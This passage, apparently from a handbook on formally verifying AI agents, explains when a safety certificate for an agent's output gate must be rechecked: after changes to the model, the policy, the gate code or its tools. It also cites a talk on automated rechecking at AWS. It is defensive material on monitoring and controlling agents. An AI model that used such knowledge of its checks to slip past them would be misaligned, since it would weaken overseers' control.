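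Some assumptions need checking only after a particular change, and the handbook calls such a change a signpost. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that becomes invalid whenever the agent's code, its model or the formal description of its field changes. This is safe but broader than some proofs require. A proof that the gate works for any model output remains valid when the shop switches models, although the shop should repeat its tests of the agent's emails. Editing the policy requires a new solver check, and editing the gate's code requires running the proof again. Adding a tool requires a new hazard analysis and ranking, because the tool may open a path that the old ones did not cover.

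Teams are more likely to repeat these checks if the build system runs them. *Formal Methods at Scale*, a summary of a talk by Byron Cook of AWS, describes such automatic rechecking as the most valuable aspect of formal verification over time. It also names two problems AWS still had to solve. Tools such as TLA+ don't connect a design to later versions of the code, and engineers need a better way to turn threats found in security reviews into formal properties.
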